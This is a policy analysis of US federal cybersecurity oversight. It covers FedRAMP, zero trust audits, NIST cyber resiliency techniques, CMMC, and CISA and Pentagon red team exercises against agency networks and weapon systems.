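The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal requirements did not "consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", so Microsoft could apparently have satisfied its assessors and still kept the 2016 key. The key also belonged to the consumer system, which even a thorough review of a government service might have left out. In the OPM theft, by contrast, the agency had ignored a rule that might have stopped the thief.

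The board mostly recommended improving the list of required protections. It asked NIST to add protections for cloud identity systems to SP 800-53, and asked FedRAMP to strengthen its logging rules and hold special reviews of important services. It also asked CISA to publish a yearly review of which protections the major providers used. These changes are sensible, but they came 15 years after the 2009 campaign showed that Chinese hackers were interested in identity systems. Agencies can update a baseline after an attack, but a state may have years to use a method before the baseline covers it.

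FedRAMP also struggled to apply the requirements it already had. ProPublica found that it approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government customers, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. For years Microsoft had been unable to provide the encryption documents that reviewers wanted. The reviewers stated their lack of confidence in late 2024, according to a passage quoted by beSpacific, so it came after the board's report. Schneier (2026) noted in *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* that the approval carried a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies.

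Because documents were missing, the reviewers could not tell whether the encryption was weak. An agency that saw only the approval might have assumed that they could. Tony Sager, another member of the review board, told ProPublica, "This is security theater."

### FedRAMP's automated evidence

FedRAMP was already redesigning its reviews when these doubts became public. FedRAMP (2025) described its old process as "onerous paperwork-based traditional review". The new one, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025 and had approved 12 low-impact services in a pilot by September, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026). Providers show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", where possible with machine-readable evidence collected by software. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report by a participant in the pilot, argues that the older reviews assessed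 security at a single moment and could not keep up with cloud software.

The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older scheme, Rev5, on 11 June, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. FedScoop reported that providers will have to update their evidence automatically whenever their systems change.

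Like the State Department's risk scores, this evidence should be fresher than written reports, but software measures only what it has been programmed to check. If FedRAMP had required a daily check for signing keys past their retirement date, and the check had covered Microsoft's consumer system, it would have flagged the 2016 key more than 750 times before the hackers began reading email in May 2023. Without that check, the software's evidence would have been fresh and accurate but would not have included the key.

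The indicators are still closely related to the old controls. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers to keep reviewing how effective their security training is, and lists the related SP 800-53 controls. Schellman, a firm that assesses providers, says most have automated only part of their evidence. Its assessors now watch the scripts run and write a detailed account of what is automated and whether the results are accurate. This is probably a better use of their time than reading policies, but it still requires a lot of writing.

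Agencies also have to read the monitoring results. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three of the systems. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review what the provider sent them.

### Whether zero trust became a checklist

The government's broader response had begun in May 2021, when President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that required agencies to encrypt their data, use two-factor login and move towards zero trust. OMB set requirements for keeping logs that August. In January 2022 it issued a zero trust strategy with 19 tasks for every agency to complete by 30 September 2024. In July 2024 it told agencies to submit new plans with targets for the end of fiscal 2026.

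Zero trust was a reasonable response to SolarWinds. It assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, and it could have hindered movement from an Orion server to anything valuable. It would have done less against the Exchange Online intrusion, in which the attackers forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key, because an agency that checks every request still has to trust whoever issues the tokens.

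The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) lists the agency's progress on all 19 tasks as of August 2024, a month before the deadline.

| When NASA expected to finish | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already done | 4 | Accept reports of software flaws from outsiders |
| October to December 2024 | 5 | Keep a complete inventory of devices |
| July 2026 to September 2029 | 6 | Require staff to use logins that resist phishing |
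| No date | 4 | Use both automated tools and expert analysis when authorising systems |

One of the four finished tasks was to submit a plan and a budget estimate. For several others, agencies only had to include the task in the plan by OMB's first deadline, in March 2022. NASA's plan included requiring phishing-resistant logins, which it expected to have in early 2029. Critics of FISMA had complained about something very similar for 20 years.

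NASA was also slow to stop requiring staff to change their passwords regularly, a rule that tends to produce weak passwords. The strategy told agencies to drop the requirement by January 2023, but NASA expected to finish in the summer of 2028.

A lack of money explains some of the delay. Congress gave agencies no extra funds for zero trust, and NASA expected to spend about $211 million by 2029 on its office systems alone. It had not started on the systems that run its missions or on those at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and did not know what that work would cost. Some of these systems may never be suitable for zero trust. The inspector general thought modern security methods were probably too risky for Voyager 1, a spacecraft launched in 1977 and now more than 15 billion miles away.

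The IRS had similar trouble. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), it rated itself at the first of four levels on five of the eight zero trust functions for protecting data, and at the second on the other three. It had encrypted its 149 most critical systems, and auditors found no problems in a sample of 50. But it cancelled plans to encrypt others after June 2025, which left 126 unencrypted. It later said it would resume. Staff had not changed the combinations on cabinets holding the cards needed to log on to the encryption servers, because they did not know they had to.

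These are real weaknesses, and an intruder could exploit some of them. But the auditors made only two recommendations, to restore lost data faster and to write a single strategic plan for managing information. The second would improve the agency's compliance but would not better protect tax returns from spies.

Four of the Pentagon's largest business IT programmes had no plans to meet its own 2027 zero trust deadline, according to MeriTalk's *GAO flags cyber data metrics failures in DoD IT projects*.

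On this evidence, zero trust became another checklist, at least in how agencies planned it and auditors measured it. It was a better checklist than many before it because its tasks reflected how recent attackers had behaved, and stealing data from agencies that completed them would probably be harder. Most of the failures were again failures to complete the tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether zero trust works. Finding out would require giving a tester access to one ordinary machine and seeing how far they could get, which neither the NASA nor the IRS audit did.

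## Designing systems for an intruder already inside

US agencies had no practical way to inspect how SolarWinds built its updates or how Microsoft protected its signing keys, but they had more control over what an intruder could do after getting in. "Assume breach" means designing and running a system as if an intruder were already inside it, an idea that also underlies the federal zero trust strategy. It suits defence against states because the defender doesn't have to think of every way in. But NIST's main guidance on the subject is about keeping organisations working during an attack, and a spy may copy files without interrupting any work.

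### The NSA and Microsoft

On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, whose NSA directorate protected national security networks, told a security forum that there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more", Fox News reported. She expected the most sophisticated attackers to go unnoticed, so she said the NSA had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", eWeek reported. WikiLeaks had recently begun publishing some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, but Plunkett declined to comment on the leak.

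The NSA's response was fairly conventional, relying on standardisation, constant auditing and sensors, according to Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised*. The agency's later advice, *Operating on a Compromised Network* (2014), is a numbered list of measures rated by importance. It separates standard practice from steps for a network with an intruder in it, though some items are both, such as using software makers' recommended security settings. The advice also includes changing passwords more often, which makes more sense when an intruder may already have the old ones.

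Microsoft dates its own "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009, a year before Plunkett's speech. Its full-time red teams attack its cloud services, but not its customers' data, and separate blue teams detect and respond to the attacks. The attacks use real adversaries' methods on live systems, so they also test whether anyone notices. Microsoft later added a "green team" to fix serious, widespread problems. A similar team could have helped OPM with its long list of overdue repairs.

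### NIST's fourteen techniques

MITRE, the research contractor that had helped break into Multics in the 1970s, published a framework in 2011 for engineering systems that may already have an intruder inside. NIST based *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160 Volume 2) on MITRE's work. The NIST publication assumes that the adversary will get in and stay for a long time. Its four goals are for systems to anticipate attacks and other trouble, withstand them, recover from them and adapt to them.

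Eight objectives sit below the goals, and a hospital can serve as an example. Staff try to prevent an attack, prepare for one, continue treating patients during it, constrain the damage, and reconstitute their records afterwards. Throughout, they need to understand which services depend on which machines. Later they may transform their working procedures or re-architect the computer system.

The techniques are the means of meeting these objectives. NIST also explains which of them work even if nobody notices the intruder.

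| Technique | What it involves | Does it depend on noticing trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive response | Change the defences as risks change | Yes, or on a warning |
| Analytic monitoring | Watch and analyse activity across the system | It is a way of noticing |
| Contextual awareness | Keep a current picture of the organisation's work, resources and threats | It is a way of noticing |
| Coordinated protection | Make separate safeguards work together | No |
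| Deception | Mislead attackers or hide valuable things from them | No |
| Diversity | Use different products or designs, so that one flaw does not affect everything | No |
| Dynamic positioning | Spread out functions and data, or move them around | Partly |
| Non-persistence | Keep services, connections and data only as long as necessary | No |
| Privilege restriction | Limit what each user and program may do | Partly |
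| Realignment | Fit systems to the work they support and remove needless risks | No |
| Redundancy | Keep several protected copies of critical resources | No |
| Segmentation | Divide the system according to importance and trust | Partly |
| Substantiated integrity | Check whether anyone has corrupted critical parts | No |
| Unpredictability | Make changes at random | No |

"Partly" means that some versions of a technique are always in place and others are used only after a warning. For example, a permanent barrier between two parts of a network works without a warning, but someone has to notice a suspicious machine before cutting it off.

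Techniques that don't rely on detection are particularly useful against states, because an intruder may have altered a router's firmware, the basic software that runs before anything else. NIST calls such changes extremely difficult to detect.

NIST expects engineers to choose techniques that fit their system rather than follow its publication as a recipe, partly because some techniques conflict. The NSA's standardisation, for example, makes odd behaviour easier to spot but reduces diversity, so a flaw in the standard product is present everywhere.

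### How four techniques affect an intruder's next step

Suppose an intruder controls an engineer's laptop and wants a design file on a server elsewhere in the company.

Suppose an intruder controls an engineer's laptop and wants a file on a company server. If the company hasn't segmented its network, the laptop can contact the server directly, and the intruder needs only a password or a flaw in the server's software. If it has, the intruder must first take over one of the few machines that can reach the server, perhaps a gateway that administrators use. The attack then takes an extra step, and the defenders know which machines to watch most closely. Segmentation offers little protection if the engineer's job requires access to the file.

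The company could also leave fake administrator passwords on the laptop. If there are four fake passwords and one real one, an intruder who picks at random has an 80% chance of trying a fake one first. Employees have no reason to use the fake passwords, so an attempt to use one is a much clearer warning than most alerts. But an intruder with inside knowledge may know which passwords are fake. The first OPM intruder stole manuals describing the agency's systems, and a recruited employee could ask a colleague.

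Diversity matters when the intruder has a zero-day for the gateway. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of holding a working zero-day for any one product. Two gateways of the same make, one behind the other, give it a 30% chance of getting through both. If the gateways are of different makes and their flaws are independent, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. However, diversity can also make theft easier. If the company keeps copies of the file on two servers of different makes, the intruder needs a flaw in only one, and the chance rises to

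1 − 0.7² = 51%.

Diversity therefore protects a secret when the attacker must defeat every product, and harms it when any one will do.

Non-persistence can remove an intruder's foothold. If the company rebuilds the laptop every night from a clean copy, the intruder has to break in again each day or hide somewhere that survives the rebuild. Malicious code in firmware may survive, and a stolen password will. An intruder who has altered the "clean" copy, much as Russian hackers altered SolarWinds' updates, will regain the foothold with each rebuild. Nightly rebuilds also won't stop an intruder who can copy the file in an afternoon.

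### The arithmetic of detection

Making an intruder take more steps also gives the defenders more chances to notice. Say the intruder has to steal a password, move to a second machine, gain an administrator's powers, find the file and copy it out. If the defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing each of the five steps, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With ten steps it would be 89%. On these figures, even fairly weak monitoring should catch most intruders.

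The chances of detection at the five steps may not be independent. A state can buy the same monitoring software as its target, build a copy of the target's network and practise until nothing triggers an alarm. If one product monitors all five steps, an attacker who has learned to evade it at the first has probably learned much of what is needed to evade it at the other four.

Imagine that half of all intruders have rehearsed in this way, and that the defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each of their steps. For the other half the chance is 38%, so the average is still 20%. The defenders will catch

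1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91%

of the intruders who haven't rehearsed, but only

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

of those who have. The overall rate is about 50%, well below the 67% that the simple calculation gives. More importantly, the state attackers are presumably in the group that the defenders usually miss. A company that measured its 20% against ordinary criminals could be badly wrong about its chances against an intelligence service.

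Some evidence suggests that one leading service, the NSA, manages these risks carefully. *The NSA's New Risk Analysis*, by Schneier, describes how operators use FOXACID, an NSA system for breaking into computers. The account draws on the disclosures of Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who took a large number of secret files from the agency in 2013. The operators follow a detailed flowchart with rules about when to stop, such as when they find a personal security product on the machine or when anything strange happens. This is evidence of caution rather than rehearsal, but it also undermines the simple calculation, because such an operator avoids the steps most likely to raise an alarm. Caution can also help the defender, since an operator who stops has not yet stolen anything.

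Defenders can make it harder for attackers to rehearse an intrusion by using some detection methods that aren't for sale. The State Department's own staff wrote its "Big Yellow Taxi" alert, so the hackers could not have bought a copy to test their methods against. Fake passwords have the same advantage if few people know about them.

### Why theft is different from disruption

The main objection to applying cyber resiliency to secrets is that recovery does not undo a theft. A hospital can use backups to restore records that attackers have scrambled, and largely return to normal. But a company cannot take back a copy of a design file that a foreign intelligence service has stolen, even though it still has the original and its work may never have been interrupted.

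NIST's goals are largely about disruption. Withstanding an attack means continuing essential work, and recovery means restoring it. Of the 14 techniques, only deception and unpredictability are specific to an adversary, while the other 12 also apply to floods and fires. Redundancy may even put a secret at greater risk, because an intruder can steal any of the copies.

The cases support this. OPM and the State Department both discovered their intruders only after the intruders had taken files or email, and both agencies kept operating. Snowden took files from the NSA less than three years after Plunkett said the agency assumed its networks were compromised.

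If the aim is to keep a secret, security measures count in full only if they prevent the theft, delay it, or detect the intruder before the copy leaves. This lowers the earlier estimate, because an alarm at the fifth step, copying the file out, may come too late. Counting only the first four steps, the chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%, even if the chances are independent. If the last three steps take one night and nobody reads the alerts until morning, only the first two steps count, and the chance falls to 36%.

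Delay is valuable mainly because it gives defenders more time to detect the intruder. Suppose they have a 3% chance of noticing the intruder on any given day. A theft that takes ten days has a 26% chance of discovery before it ends, and one that takes 60 days has an 84% chance. These figures also assume that each day's chance is independent of the others, so a rehearsed attacker would do better. If nobody is watching, the extra 50 days achieve very little. Some AI developers limit how quickly data can leave their systems for a similar reason.

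Discovering a theft afterwards still has some value, because the owner may be able to make the stolen information less useful. The CIA withdrew officers from Beijing after the OPM theft, and a company can revoke a stolen signing key. But the people whose fingerprints the OPM hackers took cannot replace them. Model weights are more like fingerprints than keys, because the developer cannot stop a stolen copy from working, although newer models may eventually make the copy less valuable.

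The objection applies to only part of the assume-breach approach. NIST's list also includes preventing attacks and limiting damage to systems that hold sensitive information. Segmentation, deception and restricted privileges can all help before an intruder gets a copy of the data out. An organisation with one very valuable secret should put most of its effort into these measures, while a hospital might reasonably start with backups.

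### Evidence from real intrusions

The case for these techniques relies heavily on engineering judgement. NIST analyses their potential effects by comparing them with a MITRE catalogue of attackers' methods. This is a sensible way to choose between techniques, but it only shows how they should affect an attack and doesn't measure how often they work.

FireEye and the State Department both found state hackers who had already got past the usual defences, though they found them late. This is some direct evidence that monitoring for an intruder inside the system can work, even against a capable state.

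Microsoft's record is less encouraging. By 2023 it had followed the "assume breach" approach for about 14 years, yet a customer had to alert it to the intrusion that used its stolen signing key. Its red teams may have prevented many other intrusions that never became public, and they may never have targeted that key, which was an old one for consumer accounts. Still, a company with a full-time red team can miss a weakness that a state attacker will find.

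This evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of cases that became public, with no comparable organisations that lacked the measures. The cases also provide almost no evidence about diversity or non-persistence. A fairer test would give a red team the same starting laptop on two copies of a network, only one of which had decoys and nightly rebuilds. The testers could measure how long the team took to reach the file and whether anyone noticed before it copied the file out. They would need several teams, because a team that had attacked one copy would already know the layout of the other.

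### Turning resiliency into contract requirements

The US government has nevertheless tried to turn some of these techniques into requirements that assessors can check. The requirements apply to contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical details of a weapon. NIST's SP 800-171 contains the ordinary requirements, and a supplement, SP 800-172, adds protection against advanced persistent threats. This is NIST's term for skilled and well-resourced attackers, in practice usually states, who pursue a target over a long period.

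NIST released the latest edition, Revision 3, on 13 May 2026. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, counts 80 new controls, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed, with much of the new material on suppliers. The controls, grouped into 17 families, are meant to make systems hard to penetrate, limit damage and provide cyber resiliency. Each entry also describes the control's intended effect on an adversary, which is unusual for a list of requirements.

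The supplement is also threat-informed because NIST based new requirements partly on threat intelligence and data from real attacks, according to the draft by Ross and Pillitteri (2025). But the requirements bind a contractor only if a federal agency selects them. In *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Pillitteri and Ross (2026) do not expect any agency to select them all.

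Defence contractors may need the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to win work. Level 3, the highest level, requires everything in Level 2 plus 24 requirements that the Pentagon selected from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172. Government assessors check the added requirements every three years, and the Pentagon expected about 1% of defence contractors to need this level, according to Latham & Watkins. Contractors must also score at least 80% on the assessment and affirm each year that they still comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025).

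If the 24 requirements count equally, 80% means meeting 20 of them. A contractor could then hold a conditional certificate with four unmet, provided that it met them within 180 days and none was required from the start. This is reasonable for a company making steady progress, but the techniques often depend on one another, and a missing barrier between two networks could matter more than the 20 requirements the contractor had met.

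Some requirements in SP 800-172 also leave blanks for the agency or contractor to fill in, such as a tool or a time period. Suppose a contractor must rebuild certain machines at a set interval, and the interval chosen is 90 days. An assessor can confirm that the contractor rebuilt them on time, but that wouldn't show whether 90 days is short enough to hinder a spy. An attack test could help answer that question.

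On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, suspended Phase II of CMMC before most of the scheme had taken effect. Phase II was due to begin on 10 November and would have brought in the outside assessments. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) blamed compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defence work. A second memo told officials to remove Level 2 outside assessments and Level 3 government assessments from new solicitations, according to Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still assess themselves against SP 800-171, and the government will check some of them.

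Cost is a better argument for pausing Level 2 than for pausing Level 3. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension, and that critics stressed the burden on smaller businesses. Level 3 would have affected only about one contractor in a hundred, but self-assessment against the ordinary list is a poor substitute for those contractors because they hold the information that states are most likely to want.

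Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic scheme that relies less on point-in-time assessments. Katie Arrington, who formerly held the post, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). In late October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Meanwhile, agencies can still write SP 800-172 requirements into individual contracts.

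## Red team tests of a federal agency and of US weapon systems

In early 2023 a red team from CISA broke into a large federal agency and spent five months in its network undetected. Pentagon testers had been taking control of new weapons in similar tests for years. These tests are some of the most direct public evidence of how well government systems resist a skilled intruder, because the testers knew what they had done and could compare it with what the defenders had seen.

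### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA calls this kind of exercise a SILENTSHIELD assessment. The law lets it look for weaknesses in civilian agencies' systems without warning them, and this agency's security centre didn't know about the test. CISA published its account in July 2024 without naming the agency. The exercise lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated a state's hackers, aiming to take over the network and find routes into others. After succeeding, it added a wider range of tools, including some typical of less skilled attackers, to see if anyone would react. The team left its traces in the logs so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack afterwards, which real state hackers might not do.

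The team got in by two routes. One was a public web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unfixed for three months. The team used it to take over a whole section of the network, but lacked the passwords to move from there to the agency's Windows computers. The other route was a phishing email to an employee who often dealt with the public. The team used that employee's computer to find a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the passwords were for accounts with broad privileges, and nobody had changed either password for more than eight years.

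The team eventually controlled the entire Windows network, including some of the agency's most important servers. It then used the agency's links to other agencies to reach a computer at one of them. CISA says that ordinary audits rarely examine such links, partly because of legal agreements and divided ownership of the networks.

Soon after using the flaw in the web server, the team told its contacts at the agency about it. The agency took more than two weeks to install the update that fixed it. In the meantime, someone published a working attack, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw.

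Defenders of control baselines can fairly cite much of this as evidence, because the team relied heavily on old flaws and weak passwords that ordinary rules already cover. But the team had little reason to try less common methods while those worked, so the exercise can't show how a fully compliant agency would have fared.

One control, the agency's identity management system, slowed the team down by blocking several common ways of reusing stolen logins. The team then looked for accounts that the agency had never enrolled in the system. An auditor who checked only that the system was running would have missed the unenrolled accounts.

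### Why the agency didn't notice

The agency's security software quarantined several of the red team's programs, including the one in the original email, but staff did not always read its alerts. Monitoring tools at the agency failed to flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a bug in the team's software generated in one afternoon.

The agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. The red team told the security centre about the exercise after five months, when even logs kept for 90 days would no longer have covered the first two months. Staff had moved other data into long-term storage without analysing it. They also didn't monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing so.

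Some system administrators became suspicious and investigated for weeks without the security centre knowing. The red team could see them searching for its files, so it moved its foothold. Other staff discussed their investigations using accounts on the network that the team controlled.

The agency's detection rules were mostly written to detect particular tools. Its defenders were used to catching their internal red teams, but CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of the rules. An organisation that hires the same testers every year may therefore get better at catching those testers without getting much better at catching state attackers. CISA's team could also read the rules from computers it had taken over, so it knew where to hide its programs.

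### What changed after the team revealed itself

For the last three months, the red team held weekly discussions with the agency's technical staff. It did not tell them which files or machines to look for, because it wanted them to develop their own ways of finding an intruder. CISA reports that the staff responded faster to known methods and found activity they had previously missed.

After the test, the agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems, and began changing the passwords on the rest. It introduced checks on servers' outgoing traffic and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch. As part of its work on the service accounts, the agency applied Pentagon configuration guides, so the attack test led it to follow a control list more closely.

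The agency responded better than OPM had to years of audit findings. However, CISA wrote its account with the agency and was describing the results of its own programme. Another unannounced test, by a team whose methods were unfamiliar to the agency, would better measure how much the agency had improved.

### CISA's other tests

CISA has published a few other red team reports, and the defenders usually did badly. CISA (2023) described an organisation with a "mature cyber posture" that never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, November 2024) covers a test of about three months that an infrastructure organisation requested. As with Cyber Essentials, organisations that volunteer may do better than the rest of their industry.

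CISA published its most informative comparison in August 2026. It had run red team tests on a government organisation and a water utility at the same time, using similar methods.

| Published | Organisation | Did defenders notice the intrusion? | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Organisation with a mature security programme | No | Two-factor login kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time on another |
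| July 2024 | Large federal agency | No, for five months | Control of the Windows network and access to another agency |
| August 2026 | Government organisation | No | Full control of the network and access to the sensitive systems it targeted |
| August 2026 | Water utility | Yes, within minutes | Full control, but only after the utility's contacts had let it back in |

At the government organisation, the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026). The staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious than the real alerts. They looked at one group of real alerts, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked them as false. The organisation had several security centres with different tools, and none could see what the others saw,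 according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). Analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems, so they tended to wait when they were unsure.

Three employees at the water utility clicked on a malicious link, and the utility's staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, CISA had the utility's contacts give the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team then took over the main network and gained access to every employee's email. The defenders detected some of its activity in the cloud, but only after it had got in. They stopped the team again at the edge of the network that runs the utility's equipment.

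This was a fairly good result for a utility worried mainly about sabotage. If its most valuable asset had been a secret in someone's email, the defenders' later alerts could have come too late.

*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing group WaterISAC, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. Two organisations are too few to establish that. But both had security centres and software that raised alerts, so an audit that checked only for these might have rated them much the same. Audits could still have found some of the weaknesses the two shared, such as the lack of a cloud setting that limits what applications can do.

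### What happened to CISA's red teams

In early 2025 the government ended two contracts for CISA red teams. Christopher Chenoweth, who worked on one of them, said the first cut had affected more than 100 people, including support staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team. It said it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication, and that its red teams were working without interruption.

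Both accounts could be true, because contractors are not CISA employees. CISA could have kept every employee on its red teams and still lost much of its capacity to run exercises.

CISA was still publishing red team reports in August 2026, although Starks notes that they have been rare. A week later, CISA was ending six kinds of free assessment for infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). These were reviews by regional staff, not red team exercises, but operators that relied on them will now have less outside help finding their weaknesses.

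### How quickly testers took control of weapons

Modern weapons run a lot of software, so a hacker might be able to disable them or read their data. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports of the Pentagon's tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary with months to spend can easily wait a few days for a password. The objection is fair, but a password that can be guessed in nine seconds is very weak. Several teams got in with default passwords they looked up on the internet.

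One system gave ordinary users fewer powers than administrators, which is a standard control. But it did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

Weapon system operators were often no better at noticing intruders than the agency CISA tested. One test team made no attempt to hide, and nobody discovered it. In another test, the warning system correctly identified the intrusion, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red. When a third team restarted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed.

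GAO chose examples from particular weapons and did not claim that they were typical of all weapons. Programmes could also fix flaws before the weapons entered service. The tests are at least nine years old, so they are better evidence of how controls can fail than of how secure today's weapons are.

### Why programme officials thought their weapons were secure

Many of the officials GAO met believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Officials at one Pentagon agency had no test results to support their confidence and instead listed the controls they had put in place. Other officials pointed out that their weapons had no direct connection to the internet. GAO replied that a radio or radar receiver can also give an attacker a way in.

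Some officials whose systems had failed tests thought the tests were unrealistic, because the testers had more information about the design than an enemy would. The NSA and the test organisations disagreed, saying the extra information made up for limits on time and money that a real adversary would not face.

The NSA's answer is persuasive when the attacker is a state, because a state may steal the design first, as one of the OPM intruders stole manuals. It is less persuasive for a small criminal group, because a successful test that relied on secret drawings would not show that such a group could do the same.

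Even officials who accepted the results did not always act on them. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment by the time of its next test, and the testers used flaws from that assessment to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding and successfully using each flaw. With 20 flaws, the chance that at least one works is

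1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Fixing one flaw lowers this to about 86%. The programme would have to fix 14 of them to bring it below 50%.

Repairs can be slow because of testing rather than neglect. One programme was supposed to install software updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. Testing matters more for an aircraft than for an email system because a faulty update could kill the crew. Until the update is installed, attackers can still exploit the weapon's known flaws.

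### A new name for the Risk Management Framework

In 2014 the Pentagon began approving its computer systems under the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a series of steps much like those civilian agencies follow under FISMA. The RMF replaced an older process that also relied on a long list of controls, and GAO described the two processes as similar.

On 24 September 2025 the Pentagon announced another replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it called "transformative" (Friedman, 2025, *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*). According to MeriTalk, the announcement followed months of promises to "blow up" the old framework. Officials said the RMF relied too much on static checklists and manual work and delayed useful systems.

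The official chart, DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches each of the five new phases with one or more steps of the RMF.

| New phase | What it involves | RMF steps on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build security into the plans from the start | Prepare, categorise, select controls |
| Build | Put the security measures in place | Implement |
| Test | Check and stress-test the system before full use | Assess |
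| Onboard | Connect the system to continuous monitoring | Authorise |
| Operations | Watch for threats and respond to them | Monitor |

All seven RMF steps remain, in the same order. Reviewers also have to check "critical controls and mandatory artifacts" before some systems can join the network, so documents are still required.

The construct could still make a practical difference. It relies more on automated checks, and a system can keep its authorisation while it is constantly monitored. An officer on duty can disconnect a system when its risk becomes too high, which could limit the damage from an attack that the monitoring detects. The plan includes penetration testing for high-risk systems. The construct looks more like an attempt to speed up the old process and add monitoring than a break with checklists.

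In *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, Price (2025) argues that the CSRMC depends on ideas already in NIST's original guidance, especially that senior leaders should set risk limits for the whole organisation. Price blames the Risk Management Framework's troubles partly on contractors having to vouch for decisions that only government leaders could make. Price works for RegScale, a compliance software company, and recommends such software as part of the solution.

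There is little public evidence of how far the Pentagon had put the construct into practice by late 2026. The old process still appears in its guidance. On a web page that uses the department's new name, DTE&A, the office that oversees testing during development, still tells programmes to use cyber test results in "RMF security control assessments". This could just be part of a gradual changeover.

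### What the testers could not do

Most of the weapon tests GAO reviewed lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours, about one working week, because outside events cut the test short. CISA's five-month test was much closer to the time a state might take, but few organisations can expect a test that long.

The tests also excluded routes that a spy would want to use. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. OPM's experience suggests that a state might begin with such a network. Another team could not use classified networks to attack its target weapon, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts.

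The CISA reports describe attacks through email, web servers and stolen passwords, not bribed employees or break-ins. Some weapon tests went further, and one found that a system could keep out remote attackers but not insiders or people physically near it, such as visitors touring a ship. A team can imitate a disloyal employee by starting with an ordinary account, as CISA did at the water utility after losing its first footholds. But that doesn't test whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee, and an employer is unlikely to let testers try blackmail.

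Skilled testers are also scarce. In fiscal 2018 the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), conducted more than 50 cyber assessments and found that military red teams still lagged behind advanced state attackers, ExecutiveGov reported. Test officials told GAO that experienced staff often left for better pay. GAO cited a 2014 RAND estimate that the best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year elsewhere.

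More recently, DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the network of systems that US Cyber Command, which runs US military hacking, uses for its operations could keep working under cyberattack. The lack of data doesn't mean the systems are weak. DOT&E repeated the request from its fiscal 2023 and 2024 reports that the command speed up work on the requirements for those systems.

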